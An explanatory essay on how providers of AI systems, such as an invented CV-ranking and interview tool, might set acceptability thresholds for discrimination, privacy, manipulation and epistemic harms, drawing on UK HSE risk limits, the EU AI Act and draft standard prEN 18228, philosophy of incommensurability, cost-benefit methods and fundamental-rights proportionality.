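# Setting acceptability thresholds for non-physical harms that lack a common unit

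## What an acceptability threshold is, and why injury-based ones do not fit

An acceptability threshold is the line between pass and fail for a harm, set before anyone tests the system that might cause it. Engineers have long set such thresholds for death and injury, for example in chemical plants and nuclear power stations. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems now have to set them for non-physical harms, meaning harms other than bodily injury or property damage. The main ones here are discrimination, privacy intrusion, manipulation, and epistemic harm, which is damage to a person's or a public's ability to form true and well-grounded beliefs.

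A factory can report how many of its workers died last year, but no company can report how much its chatbot manipulated people. Even if one could, nobody would know how to weigh that amount of manipulation against a given amount of discrimination. European Union law still requires the providers of some AI systems to decide whether the risk that remains to people's fundamental rights is acceptable, but it does not set an acceptable level.

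### How safety engineers set a threshold

In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The acceptability threshold applies to the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it identifies or analyses any particular risk. This order matters because someone who has already seen the test results can pick a threshold that the system meets.

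*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions and gives figures for the upper and lower limits as a yearly risk of death. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever their benefits, barring exceptional reasons. This region begins at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". Risks below 1 in a million are broadly acceptable for both groups, and HSE would not usually ask for further action. Across a workforce of 10,000, the upper limit corresponds to ten deaths a year and the lower limit to one death a century.

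A risk between those lines is tolerable only if the employer keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Suppose a machine guard would cut the yearly risk of death for each of 500 workers from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000. Expected deaths would fall from 0.1 a year to 0.05, so the guard would save one life every twenty years on average. The employer compares that gain with the cost of the guard. HSE weights the comparison towards safety, so the employer can refuse to install the guard only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the gain.

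The upper limit rests on equity, the principle that every individual is entitled to some minimum of protection, however profitable the activity that puts them at risk. ALARP rests mostly on utility and requires employers to keep reducing risk even when they are well within the limit. In practice ALARP is usually the stricter requirement, and HSE concedes that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the limit for workers, and in services it was 1 in 388,565.

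HSE also treats the figures as guidelines and offers them only for risks of death. Even for those risks, it does not decide by the figures alone. Gas killed about 1 in 1,510,000 people a year in Great Britain in the late 1990s, a risk within the broadly acceptable region. HSE still stepped up enforcement, because some of the deaths happened where landlords had skipped cheap safety checks and left their tenants, often young people, to bear the risk.

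### What makes the method work

HSE can count deaths at work because each has a recorded date and place, and it can divide that count by the number of workers to get a rate. People agree on severity well enough for a fatal fall and a fatal electrocution to count equally in the rate. HSE can also compare the risk of death in construction with that in mining, or defend its one-in-a-million line by pointing out that people accept similar risks when they use electricity or fly.

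Even in safety, these features are sometimes weak or missing. HSE admits that there are no generally agreed weights for a child's death relative to an elderly person's, or for death from a dreaded cause such as cancer. For many hazardous substances, nobody can confidently estimate the probability of illness from a given exposure, so regulators limit the concentration in the air instead. That concentration is a proxy measure, a measurable quantity that stands in for a harm nobody can measure directly. Toxicology provides the evidence linking the two, often with a safety factor to allow for gaps in that evidence. The method can therefore still work without one of these features if something credible replaces it.

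### Four harms and an invented hiring tool

The running example is an invented hiring tool that its provider sells to employers. The tool ranks applicants' CVs against the job description, interviews the applicants near the top of the ranking by chat, and gives the recruiter a score and a short written summary for each interviewee. The recruiter decides whom to hire. A tool like this could cause all four harms without injuring anyone.

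Discrimination means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin, or applying a rule that looks neutral but puts such a group at an unjustified disadvantage. The invented tool could do this by marking applicants down for gaps in employment, so that mothers who took time out to raise children fall below the cutoff. The provider can at least count how many women and how many men reach the interview. But the selection rate for women is meaningful only when compared with the rate for men with similar qualifications, whereas a fatality rate is meaningful on its own. People often dispute which qualifications should count as similar. An employer who regards continuous experience as a real requirement of the job will compare candidates differently from an applicant who regards it as a stand-in for sex.

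Privacy intrusion means obtaining, inferring or using information about people beyond what they have agreed to or what the law allows. The invented tool could infer from an applicant's chat answers that she is pregnant and put this in the recruiter's summary. The provider could count such inferences, for example by checking transcripts against summaries, but there is no agreed measure of how severe each one is. One applicant may lose the job because of the same inference that leaves another unaffected, and many people would say both were wronged. Counting a thousand inferences therefore doesn't measure total harm in the way that counting deaths does.

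Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement instead of informing it. The invented tool could tell an applicant, falsely, that her rivals have accepted lower pay and that she must name a figure at once. Manipulation is hard even to count, because a person who has given in to it may well believe that she made up her own mind, whereas a worker who loses a finger knows it. An auditor can count the suspect messages in a transcript, but that count does not show how many of them worked as manipulation. A statement about rivals' pay might be true and useful, and an applicant who already meant to ask for the lower sum lost nothing by hearing a false one.

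Epistemic harm fits an injury-based threshold least well of the four. The invented tool could send rejected applicants fluent but made-up reasons for their rejection. Someone could count the false messages, but the harm is that they weaken an applicant's ability to work out what employers want. This harm builds up over many messages from many sources, so it does not happen in a single event. It also has no accepted severity scale, and once such tools are everywhere, there is no unaffected public to compare with.

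### Three problems that are easy to confuse

People who say these harms "cannot be measured" may be referring to any of three problems, and solving one does not solve the others.

One problem is that even a single harm may have no measure. If nobody can tell whether the new version of the invented tool manipulates applicants more or less than the old one, there is no scale on which to set a threshold. The problem is severe for manipulation and epistemic harm and milder for discrimination.

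Another problem is the lack of a common unit, a single scale on which different harms can be added and traded off. Even with a perfect measure for each harm, the provider might find that asking fewer personal questions in the chat reduces privacy intrusion but makes the scores less accurate for applicants with unusual careers, which worsens discrimination. To decide whether that trade is worth making, it would need to put both effects on one scale. Philosophers call values incommensurable when no such scale exists. Money is the usual candidate, but its use is contested. The provider can set four thresholds and check each one separately without a common unit. It needs one when a safeguard against one harm makes another worse, or when somebody asks whether the system as a whole is acceptable.

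The remaining problem is who has the authority to set the threshold. Better measurement cannot solve it, as the history of the British figures for death shows. HSE traces its guidelines on tolerable risk to Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Layfield asked HSE to publish such guidelines and held that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. For industrial sites, HSE treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. That criterion comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Engineers calculated the accident frequencies there, but elected politicians decided that people should live with them. The risks came before Parliament, and ministers deemed them just tolerable after improvements.

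### What the EU AI Act demands

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, classes certain uses as high-risk, including recruitment. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system, roughly the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must then eliminate or reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible, and take further measures against what remains. Under Article 9(5), the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system must both be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9(8) requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance.

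The passive "judged" does not specify who decides. The provider decides first, and a regulator may disagree later. "Acceptable" is also unclear. The Commission's 2021 proposal called for reducing risks "as far as possible" through design, but lawmakers dropped the phrase. Legal scholars now disagree about whether a provider may weigh the cost of a safeguard against the risk it removes, as ALARP allows. Some doubt that risk management is suited to rights at all.

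The Commission left the detail to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. In May 2026 they released a draft standard, *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228), for comment. Under its scope clause, providers must establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Providers set their own thresholds using the method it prescribes.

The draft's layout follows the three problems fairly closely. Clause 4.4 sets the requirements for acceptability criteria. One part covers the process for setting and updating criteria for residual risk, where a provider will run into the lack of a measure. Another covers criteria for the overall residual risk, where the lack of a common unit becomes hard to avoid because a single judgment has to cover both pregnancy inferences and skewed rankings. The problem of authority arises in clause 4.2.2, which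 makes the provider's own management responsible for the policy for establishing the criteria.

Two annexes offer guidance without adding requirements. According to the contents list in the German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), Annex C covers fundamental rights. It starts with who is legally obliged to respect a right, since some rights bind only states while others also bind private companies. It then covers the right's scope, strength and character, and finally how to assess the extent of an interference with it. Annex D, about one page long, covers the objective evidence behind the criteria.

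The draft's definitions of risk and harm fit non-physical harms poorly. In the sample pages reproduced in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, risk is defined as in safety engineering, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The definition of harm comes from an international safety guide, but the draft adds "interference with fundamental rights" to injury and damage to health. According to one note, interference requires no detriment, so someone who reads another person's data without consent has interfered with that person's privacy even if nothing follows. Another note says that severity need not be a number. The formula therefore covers harms that may have no consequences to grade. Epistemic harm fits even less well, because it counts only where it damages someone's health or interferes with a recognised right, and it is not obvious which right the made-up rejection reasons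 would affect. The draft also defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", and it is odd to leave that judgment to a company's management.

The drafters had little existing work to draw on. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that the EU had never before used product standards of this kind to attest compliance with fundamental rights. In *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on a forum for standards experts, Prinzie observed that many methods exist for defining acceptable risks to health and safety, but that methods for fundamental rights are lacking. Her example was a system that wrongly rejects a student from an education programme. The system's benefits to others would typically not make up for that infringement.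 She asked for suggestions, and the only reply gave the sensible advice to combine technical, legal and ethical perspectives and involve the people affected, but it did not specify an acceptable level of risk.

As of early December 2026, prEN 18228 is still a draft. DIN took comments on it in Germany until 11 November, and iTeh Standards lists a planned publication date of 30 March 2027, which could move earlier or later. Under an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft approved at the enquiry stage can skip the formal vote, with any comments left for the next version. Approval is not guaranteed, however. A companion draft on quality management failed its enquiry in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation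 Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). CEN and CENELEC approved a version of it in June, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it became a harmonised standard on 14 October. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission for more openness about the drafting process.

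Once the EU's Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to conform with the duties the standard covers. Lawmakers have postponed those duties, partly to allow time for the standards to appear. National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products. The invented hiring tool is a stand-alone system, so its provider has until December 2027 to decide how much of each harm is acceptable.

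## Attempts to build a common unit

If all four harms were measured on one scale, a provider could add them up and see whether a safeguard reduced one harm by more than it increased another. Economists, courts and health researchers have built scales for things that seem hard to measure, and a provider could try to use one of these. Some philosophers think no common scale can exist for certain values, and if they are right, collecting better data will not make it possible to build one for those values.

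### What philosophers mean by incommensurable

The philosopher Ruth Chang writes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) that incommensurable things "lack a common measure", and that her colleagues use the term for a jumble of related ideas. In a weaker sense, no scale measures how much better one option is than another, although people may still be able to rank them. In a stronger sense, which the legal philosopher Joseph Raz used, the options cannot be ranked either, because neither is better and they are not equally good. Harms that are incommensurable even in the weaker sense cannot be added together.

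The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* presents Raz's example of a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but if they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong. Chang calls this the small-improvement argument.

The same argument applies to the hypothetical hiring tool. Suppose version A asks few personal questions, and in every 1,000 interviews it infers 10 pregnancies and wrongly marks down 40 people with unusual careers. Version B asks more personal questions, and in the same number of interviews it infers 30 pregnancies and wrongly marks down 20 such people.

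1. Taking both harms into account, neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. Version A+, which infers 9 pregnancies and otherwise matches A, is better than A.
3. A+ is still not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A and not better than B, so A and B are not equally good.

Hardly anyone would deny the second step, so critics dispute the others. Some say that one version is better but we don't know which. Others, including the philosopher John Broome, attribute the problem to vagueness. "Better than" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, and in such cases counting a man's hairs does not settle whether he is bald. On that view it is neither true nor false that A is better than B, so the first step is too strong.

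Chang accepts the steps but denies that "better", "worse" and "equal" are the only ways two things can compare. She thinks they can also be "on a par". To compare the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, she imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, and Chang holds that one small step along the line cannot destroy comparability, so she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. The weak point is the claim about small steps, because similar reasoning would prove that plucking hairs one at a time never makes anyone bald.

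If ignorance is the only obstacle to comparing these harms, research could in principle find the exchange rate between inferring that someone is pregnant and wrongly marking down an applicant, but if Chang or Broome is right, there may be no exact rate to find.

Harms can be roughly compared whether or not they share a unit. The forum post *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF* quotes an example of Chang's about justice and mercy. Even if those two values share no unit, a state policy of proportionate punishment does more for political legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket. Similarly, a hiring tool that rejects every woman is worse than one that infers a single pregnancy. These cases are easy to rank because they are so far apart, but a provider usually has to choose between versions as close as A and B.

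Some theories of choice let the provider pick either version in such a case, since neither is worse than the other. *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting* notes that in health care, the more incommensurability people accept, the more options they can initially justify. This freedom is convenient for a company with a product to sell, but a known danger is that a series of swaps can make the product worse. Suppose the provider replaces A with a slightly worse version of B, which infers 31 pregnancies, and later replaces that with a slightly worse version of A, which infers 11. It could defend each swap by saying that the new version was not worse than the one it replaced, yet the tool would now be plainly worse than the original A. A threshold of 10 inferences per 1,000 interviews, fixed at the start, would have blocked both swaps.

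### Willingness to pay

Money already works as a common unit for risks of death. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) explains how US agencies calculate the "value of a statistical life". If people will pay at most $90 to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, then 100,000 of them would together pay $9 million to prevent one expected death, which is about the value agencies use. The figure applies to small risks and does not imply that a person would accept that sum in exchange for her life.

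Economists can ask people to put a price on something in two ways. Willingness to pay is the most someone would give to obtain or keep it, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to part with it. The two amounts seem to be about the same for risks of death at work, according to Sunstein, but they differ greatly for privacy.

Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, surveyed 2,416 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but wanted $80 a month to allow access to it. This ratio is 16 to 1, while studies of other goods often find about 2 to 1. Suppose the invented tool intrudes on the privacy of 10,000 applicants for a month, and a safeguard that would prevent this costs $200,000. The intrusion is valued at $50,000 using the $5 figure and $800,000 using the $80 figure, so the safeguard appears worth its cost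 only with the second figure.

The gap also appears when people make real choices involving money, which they may consider more carefully than survey questions with no money at stake. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) ran an experiment with 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. Each woman received a gift card for filling in a decoy survey. In the four main groups, she could end up with either a $10 card whose purchases nobody would link to her name or a $12 card whose purchases the researchers would link to her name. The groups differed only in how the researchers presented the choice.

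| Starting point | Share choosing the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Holds the anonymous card, may swap it for the $12 card | 52.1% |
| Holds neither, reads about the anonymous card first | 42.2% |
| Holds neither, reads about the anonymous card second | 26.7% |
| Holds the $12 card, may swap it for the anonymous card | 9.7% |

Women who already had anonymity were about five times as likely to choose it as women who had to give up $2 to get it. Standard economic theory predicts the same split in all four groups, since they faced the same two final outcomes. The order of description had a weaker effect that was only borderline significant. A fifth group chose between a $12 anonymous card and a $10 identified one, and 95.7% took the anonymous card, so the shoppers were paying attention.

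The experiment covered purchase data and women at one mall, so its percentages will not apply to inferences about pregnancy. A larger worry is the feedback loop Acquisti and colleagues describe, in which people who feel they have little privacy tend to value it less and sell it more readily, which leaves them with even less. A threshold based on the prices people accept would therefore loosen as intrusion became more common.

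Some people refuse to name a price. *Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets* found high rates of refusal, and offering people a share of the profits did not make them more willing. Such refusal fits an argument by Raz, who imagined someone offering a person a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. He argued that the usual indignation makes sense because part of valuing companionship is refusing to trade it for money. Economists who drop refusers from the sample may be excluding the people who object most.

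Willingness to pay would be the wrong basis for valuing discrimination even if everyone named a price. Sunstein supposes that people who use wheelchairs would pay $200 a year for independent access to public toilets. That would not justify charging them for it, because disability law does not make equal access depend on willingness to pay. Willingness to pay also depends on what a person can afford, and job applicants are often short of money.

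Sunstein elsewhere defends cost-benefit analysis as the best available method for capturing the human consequences of regulation. Yet Winegar and Sunstein advise policymakers to give both measures of the value of data privacy little or no attention, at least until someone has dealt with people's biases and lack of information.

### Damages in court

Courts have to name a sum for non-physical harm even without a good measure of it. In the UK, an employment tribunal can compensate a victim of discrimination for injury to feelings. The law firm MFMac's *Guidelines on discrimination compensation updated* (2026) explains that the Court of Appeal set out three compensation bands because hurt feelings are so difficult to value. The presidents of the employment tribunals update these "Vento bands" every year. For claims presented from 6 April 2026, *Eighth Addendum to Presidential Guidance* (Walker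 and Clarke, 2026) gives £1,300 to £12,600 for less serious cases, £12,600 to £37,700 for the middle band and £37,700 to £62,900 for the most serious, with more in exceptional cases.

The bands measure the victim's distress, so they are not a ready-made severity scale in pounds. An applicant who never learns that the invented tool marked her down for a career break feels no distress about it, although she has lost the same chance of a job as an applicant who finds out. The yearly updates follow retail prices and do not reflect new evidence about how much discrimination hurts.

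A tribunal also makes an award only after it has found the discrimination unlawful, so even £1,300 does not mark an acceptable amount of discrimination. A company that unlawfully rejected 100 women, paid each £5,000 and earned £2 million from the practice could treat the £500,000 as a fee for breaking the law and carry on.

EU data protection law has no bands. The facts of *Österreichische Post* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023, C-300/21) resemble the invented tool's pregnancy inference. An Austrian company used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings and inferred, without one man's consent, that he had a strong affinity with a particular party. The company never passed the inference on, but he felt upset and exposed, and claimed €1,000. The lower Austrian courts rejected his claim, and the appeal court reasoned that such feelings were not serious enough to qualify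 under national law.

The EU judges held that a person can get compensation for a breach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, only if they suffered damage. But national courts cannot require the damage to reach a minimum seriousness, partly because different courts would set that minimum at different levels. The judges left the amounts to each country's own rules, so compensation for the same upset may differ between countries.

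Later rulings have kept to this approach. In a September 2025 case about a bank that had disclosed a job applicant's failed salary negotiations, the judges accepted that worry or anger can count as damage if the person proves it, according to heise online's *Job application data breach*. They added that the seriousness of the bank's fault must not affect the amount of compensation. In March 2026, in a case involving the company Brillen Rottler, the Court of Justice of the European Union repeated that even minimal damage counts but that alleging fear is not enough. So a provider cannot infer from these cases that an intrusion below some level of seriousness is acceptable.

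### Break-even analysis

A regulator who cannot price a benefit can still work out how much it would have to be worth to justify the cost. Sunstein recommends this method, called break-even analysis, when agencies cannot quantify everything. If a measure costs C, brings other benefits worth B, and prevents N cases of a harm the regulator cannot price, the measure is justified only if preventing each case is worth at least (C − B) ÷ N.

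The US government used this method in a rule on disability access to account for the dignity of people who need accessible toilets. Bayefsky, in *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis*, quotes the government's result for one type of toilet. The requirement would break even if disabled users valued being safer, more independent and spared humiliation and stigma at "just under 5 cents per use". At 5 cents, it would take 20 million uses to cover each $1 million of cost that exceeded the priced benefits. The government only had to judge whether avoiding humiliation is worth more than 5 cents, as most people would agree it is, without knowing its exact value.

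Most cases are harder to decide. Suppose a safeguard for the invented tool costs £60,000 a year and saves £10,000 in legal fees, for a net cost of £50,000. If it prevents 500 pregnancy inferences, it breaks even when preventing each one is worth £100, but if it prevents only 5, that value rises to £10,000. Sunstein suggests looking for upper and lower bounds, or for comparable cases that already have a value. The Vento bands are one candidate. £100 is far below the lowest award, and £10,000 is near the top of the lower band. But the comparison is loose, because the bands are for proven hurt from discrimination, and many of these inferences will cause no hurt. When neither bounds nor comparisons help, Sunstein would have the agency identify the missing information and state the conditions under which the benefits would justify the costs.

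Bayefsky objects to putting any price on dignity, partly because the 5 cents cover safety and independence as well as humiliation, and nobody can work out dignity's share. She also argues that any price, high or low, assigns dignity the wrong kind of value. An agency may decide that protecting dignity in some case costs too much, but it should recognise a loss that money does not replace. Finally, she worries that officials will carry a price from one context into another where it does not belong.

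The legal scholar Arden Rowell replies that people spend money to protect things they regard as priceless, such as a child's life, so what they spend is at least a partial measure of their value. On this view, refusing to use that measure risks treating the benefit as worth nothing. Bayefsky answers that someone can be willing to spend money on a good without thinking of it in terms of money. Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral commitments in cost-benefit analysis*, side with the economists. They concede that the welfare of people who care about moral values is not the main reason to protect those values. But people suffer when others violate them, and Posner and Sunstein think willingness to pay is the best measure of that loss.

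The dispute changes little for a single decision, since Bayefsky also allows an agency to weigh unpriced dignity against a cost in dollars. It matters more for later decisions, because once "5 cents" appears in an official document, somebody working on prison conditions or medical records may reuse it, even though the figure was only the minimum needed to justify one type of toilet.

### Severity weights

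Health researchers compare diseases by years of healthy life lost rather than by money. They give each condition a weight between 0, for full health, and 1, for a state as bad as death, and multiply that weight by the number of years the condition lasts. Ten years with a condition weighted 0.2 count as two lost years of healthy life. Deafness and back pain then share a unit, and researchers can add both to years lost through early death.

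Building such weights for privacy or discrimination would not be technically difficult. Researchers would first need a list of standard harms, described so that everyone pictures the same thing. One description might be "An employer learns of your pregnancy before deciding whether to hire you." They would then show a large sample of people many pairs of harms, ask which harm in each pair is worse, and derive the weights from the answers.

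Fixing the ends of the scale would be harder. Most people understand full health and death, the two ends of the health scale, but total loss of privacy has no such clear meaning, and it is not obvious what the worst possible discrimination would be. Duration is also hard to specify, because a broken leg heals, whereas an inference about pregnancy may matter for one afternoon or throughout someone's career. Researchers would also have to define in what respect one harm is worse than another. In health surveys, they can ask which of two people is healthier. When comparing a pregnancy inference with a biased ranking, "worse" might refer to distress, lost income or disrespect, and each could produce a different order.

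The answers might not be stable either. If the order in which shoppers read about two gift cards can sway their choice, the wording of a survey could change the weights. Organisations usually settle for ordered grades such as "limited" and "severe", which need no fixed endpoints but have no meaningful sum.

Good weights would still leave a moral problem. If one discriminatory rejection had a weight of 0.5 and one trivial privacy intrusion a weight of 0.001, the provider could justify the rejection by preventing 501 trivial intrusions. Many people would deny that preventing small intrusions, however many, could justify discriminating against someone. The survey's results could not prove them wrong, because its design would already assume that the two harms can be traded off.

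### What money can still do

A provider can use money to rank remedies without pricing the harm. Suppose one filter for the invented tool costs £40,000 and prevents 400 pregnancy inferences, while another costs £30,000 and prevents 60. The first costs £100 per inference prevented and the second £500, so the first is better value, whatever preventing an inference is worth. This comparison works only for harms of the same kind and about equal seriousness.

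Comparing costs in money can also reveal inconsistencies that would otherwise go unnoticed. If the provider pays £500 to prevent each inference about applicants for management jobs but refuses to pay £50 to prevent each one about applicants for warehouse jobs, it should explain why. There may be a good reason, such as a difference in what employers do with the information.

Both calculations help the provider decide which safeguards to buy, much as the ALARP principle does for factory owners, but neither shows whether the remaining inferences are acceptable. If the provider set its acceptability threshold by weighing harm against benefit in pounds, a tool that became ten times as profitable could discriminate against ten times as many people and still pass. HSE's upper limit on the risk of death rules out that kind of trade.

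## Setting absolute limits from fundamental rights

An absolute limit is an acceptability threshold that no benefit may outweigh. HSE's upper limit on the risk of death is close to absolute, but HSE permits higher risks for exceptional reasons. For non-physical harms, absolute limits usually come from the law of fundamental rights, such as the rights to privacy and equal treatment.

These limits rest on the idea that a right protects little if anyone can override it by pointing to a large enough gain for other people. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called rights "trumps" for this reason. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick called them "side constraints" and distinguished them from goals. Someone whose goal is to minimise rights violations will commit one violation to prevent two, but someone who treats rights as constraints on their own conduct will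 not. Suppose the provider of the invented hiring tool could secretly work out which applicants are pregnant, and use that to catch employers who unlawfully reject them. This might be justified if the provider's only goal were to minimise violations, but a constraint against secret inferences rules it out.

A provider can apply an absolute limit without a common unit, because it only has to know whether the tool does the forbidden thing. Limits that forbid acts also cannot conflict, since the provider can respect all of them at once, if necessary by not selling the tool. But they do not help the provider choose between two versions of the tool that both respect them.

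### Absolute rights, qualified rights and the essence

Few legal rights are absolute. Article 4 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment without exception, and the European Convention on Human Rights has the same ban. In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), a police officer threatened a kidnapper with severe pain to find out where he was holding a boy the police believed was alive. The European Court of Human Rights held that the threat violated the ban, and that even trying to save a life could not justify it.

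Most rights that an AI system might affect are qualified, so the law allows some interference with them. They include the rights to private life, data protection and freedom of expression, as well as a company's freedom to conduct a business. Article 52(1) of the Charter requires any interference to be provided for by law, to be proportionate and to "respect the essence of those rights and freedoms". The essence is an absolute limit within a qualified right. No aim can justify a measure that destroys it, so a court does not need to weigh the aim against the interference.

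Two rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union show roughly where the essence of privacy lies. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the court struck down a law that made telecoms companies keep records of who had contacted whom, when and from where. It found the law disproportionate, but held that it left the essence of privacy intact because it did not give access to the content of messages. In *Schrems* (2015), the court held that giving authorities general access to the content did compromise the essence.

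Neither ruling defines "essence", and scholars disagree about what the term adds. On one theory, every right has a fixed core, which would give a provider an absolute limit. On another, the essence is whatever remains after a properly conducted proportionality test, so it sets no separate limit. The Charter mainly binds EU institutions and member states, so it applies to private companies mostly through legislation such as the GDPR and the AI Act.

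### The proportionality test

Suppose an employer wants the invented tool to ask applicants about past illnesses in order to predict absences. The proportionality test has four steps:

1. **Legitimate aim.** Having enough staff for each shift is a legitimate aim.
2. **Suitability.** The questions must help to achieve that aim. If past illness doesn't predict absence in this job, the employer fails here.
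3. **Necessity.** There must be no less intrusive way that works as well. The tool could describe the shifts and ask whether the applicant can work them.
4. **Balance.** The gain must be worth the intrusion.

A provider can apply the first three steps without a common unit, and those steps can rule out a lot. If a question about shifts predicts absence just as well as one about illness, the question about illness fails without any weighing. More often, the less intrusive question works slightly less well, and the case goes to the fourth step, where someone has to compare privacy with staffing.

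### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal theorist Robert Alexy tried to give the fourth step a structure. In *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), he graded the interference with one principle and the importance of satisfying the competing one as light, moderate or serious, and assigned these grades the numbers 1, 2 and 4. The full formula is:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

I₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the first principle, here privacy. I₂ is how important the measure is for the competing principle, here the employer's freedom to run a business. A is the abstract weight of each principle, which cancels out if the two are equal. R is the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side, scored 1 if they are certain, ½ if plausible and ¼ if merely not evidently false. The first principle takes precedence if W is above 1, and the second does if W is below 1.

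For the questions about illness, we assume the two principles have equal abstract weight. The intrusion on privacy is serious (4) and certain (1). The benefit to the employer is moderate (2), and it is only plausible (½) that the answers predict absence. So W = (4 × 1) ÷ (2 × ½) = 4, and privacy takes precedence.

Now suppose the employer produces solid evidence that the answers predict absence, while a new safeguard makes it only plausible that the intrusion is serious. Then W = (4 × ½) ÷ (2 × 1) = 1, a stalemate, in which case Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature. That makes sense when a court reviews a law, but the provider of a hiring tool has no comparable authority.

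The standard objection is that the formula brings back a common scale. Alexy replied that judges do not measure privacy against business directly. They compare how much each matters from the standpoint of the constitution, and people can argue rationally about whether an interference is light or serious. This is a fair defence of the three grades, since hardly anyone would let a light benefit justify a serious intrusion. It is less convincing once the grades are multiplied by reliability. If the grades were 1, 2 and 3, the stalemate above would become (3 × ½) ÷ (2 × 1) = 0.75, and the employer would win. Alexy doubled the grades because he thought a right's protection should strengthen more than proportionally as the interference deepens. But that is not a reason to choose 4 rather than 5 as the top grade, and at 5 privacy would win.

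Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, suggest working out an order of severity from past decisions. Courts that prefer A to B and B to C gradually reveal how they rank different interests. Gasiola and colleagues add that economists take such rankings to rest on underlying quantities. But a ranking alone doesn't show how large those quantities are, and on Chang's view some pairs of options have no ranking.

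The formula also cannot produce an absolute limit, because however serious the intrusion, an equally serious interest on the other side can match it. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas made a related objection to balancing, arguing that rights lose their strict priority over policy goals once judges treat them as values to weigh.

### How Article 5 of the AI Act sets limits

Lawmakers can avoid repeating this exercise for every product by prohibiting certain uses in advance, as they did in Article 5 of the AI Act. *The European Union's AI Act* (Smuha and Yeung, 2025) describes the original list, which includes some forms of manipulation, social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and the inference of emotions in workplaces and schools. Regulators have begun to check compliance. Denmark's digital agency announced in September 2026 that it had completed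 its first inspections (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

Multiplying probability by severity would not produce such a list. Suppose, with made-up severities, that one harm has a severity of 1,000 and a probability of 1 in 100,000, while another has a severity of 1 and a probability of 1 in 10. The products are 0.01 and 0.1, so the trivial harm looks ten times worse. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act instead takes a "severity-first" approach, in which lawmakers first ask how severe the harm to a right would be and consider probability only afterwards, if at all.

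The bans vary in how much they leave to judgment. The ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so someone has to estimate how likely harm is. The ban on emotion recognition requires no evidence of harm. The ban on live facial recognition by police in public places has exceptions, subject to prior authorisation, for finding victims, preventing imminent threats and locating people suspected of serious crimes. Smuha and Yeung warn that these exceptions encourage states to install the cameras everywhere, ready for wider use later.

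Gasiola and colleagues take exceptions like these as evidence that the Act balances harm against purpose even in its most severe category. That seems right about the lawmakers, who reached the limit by weighing and can amend it. For a provider, however, the limit is absolute. It can use an exception the lawmakers wrote, but it cannot create another by showing that its own emotion detector is unusually beneficial.

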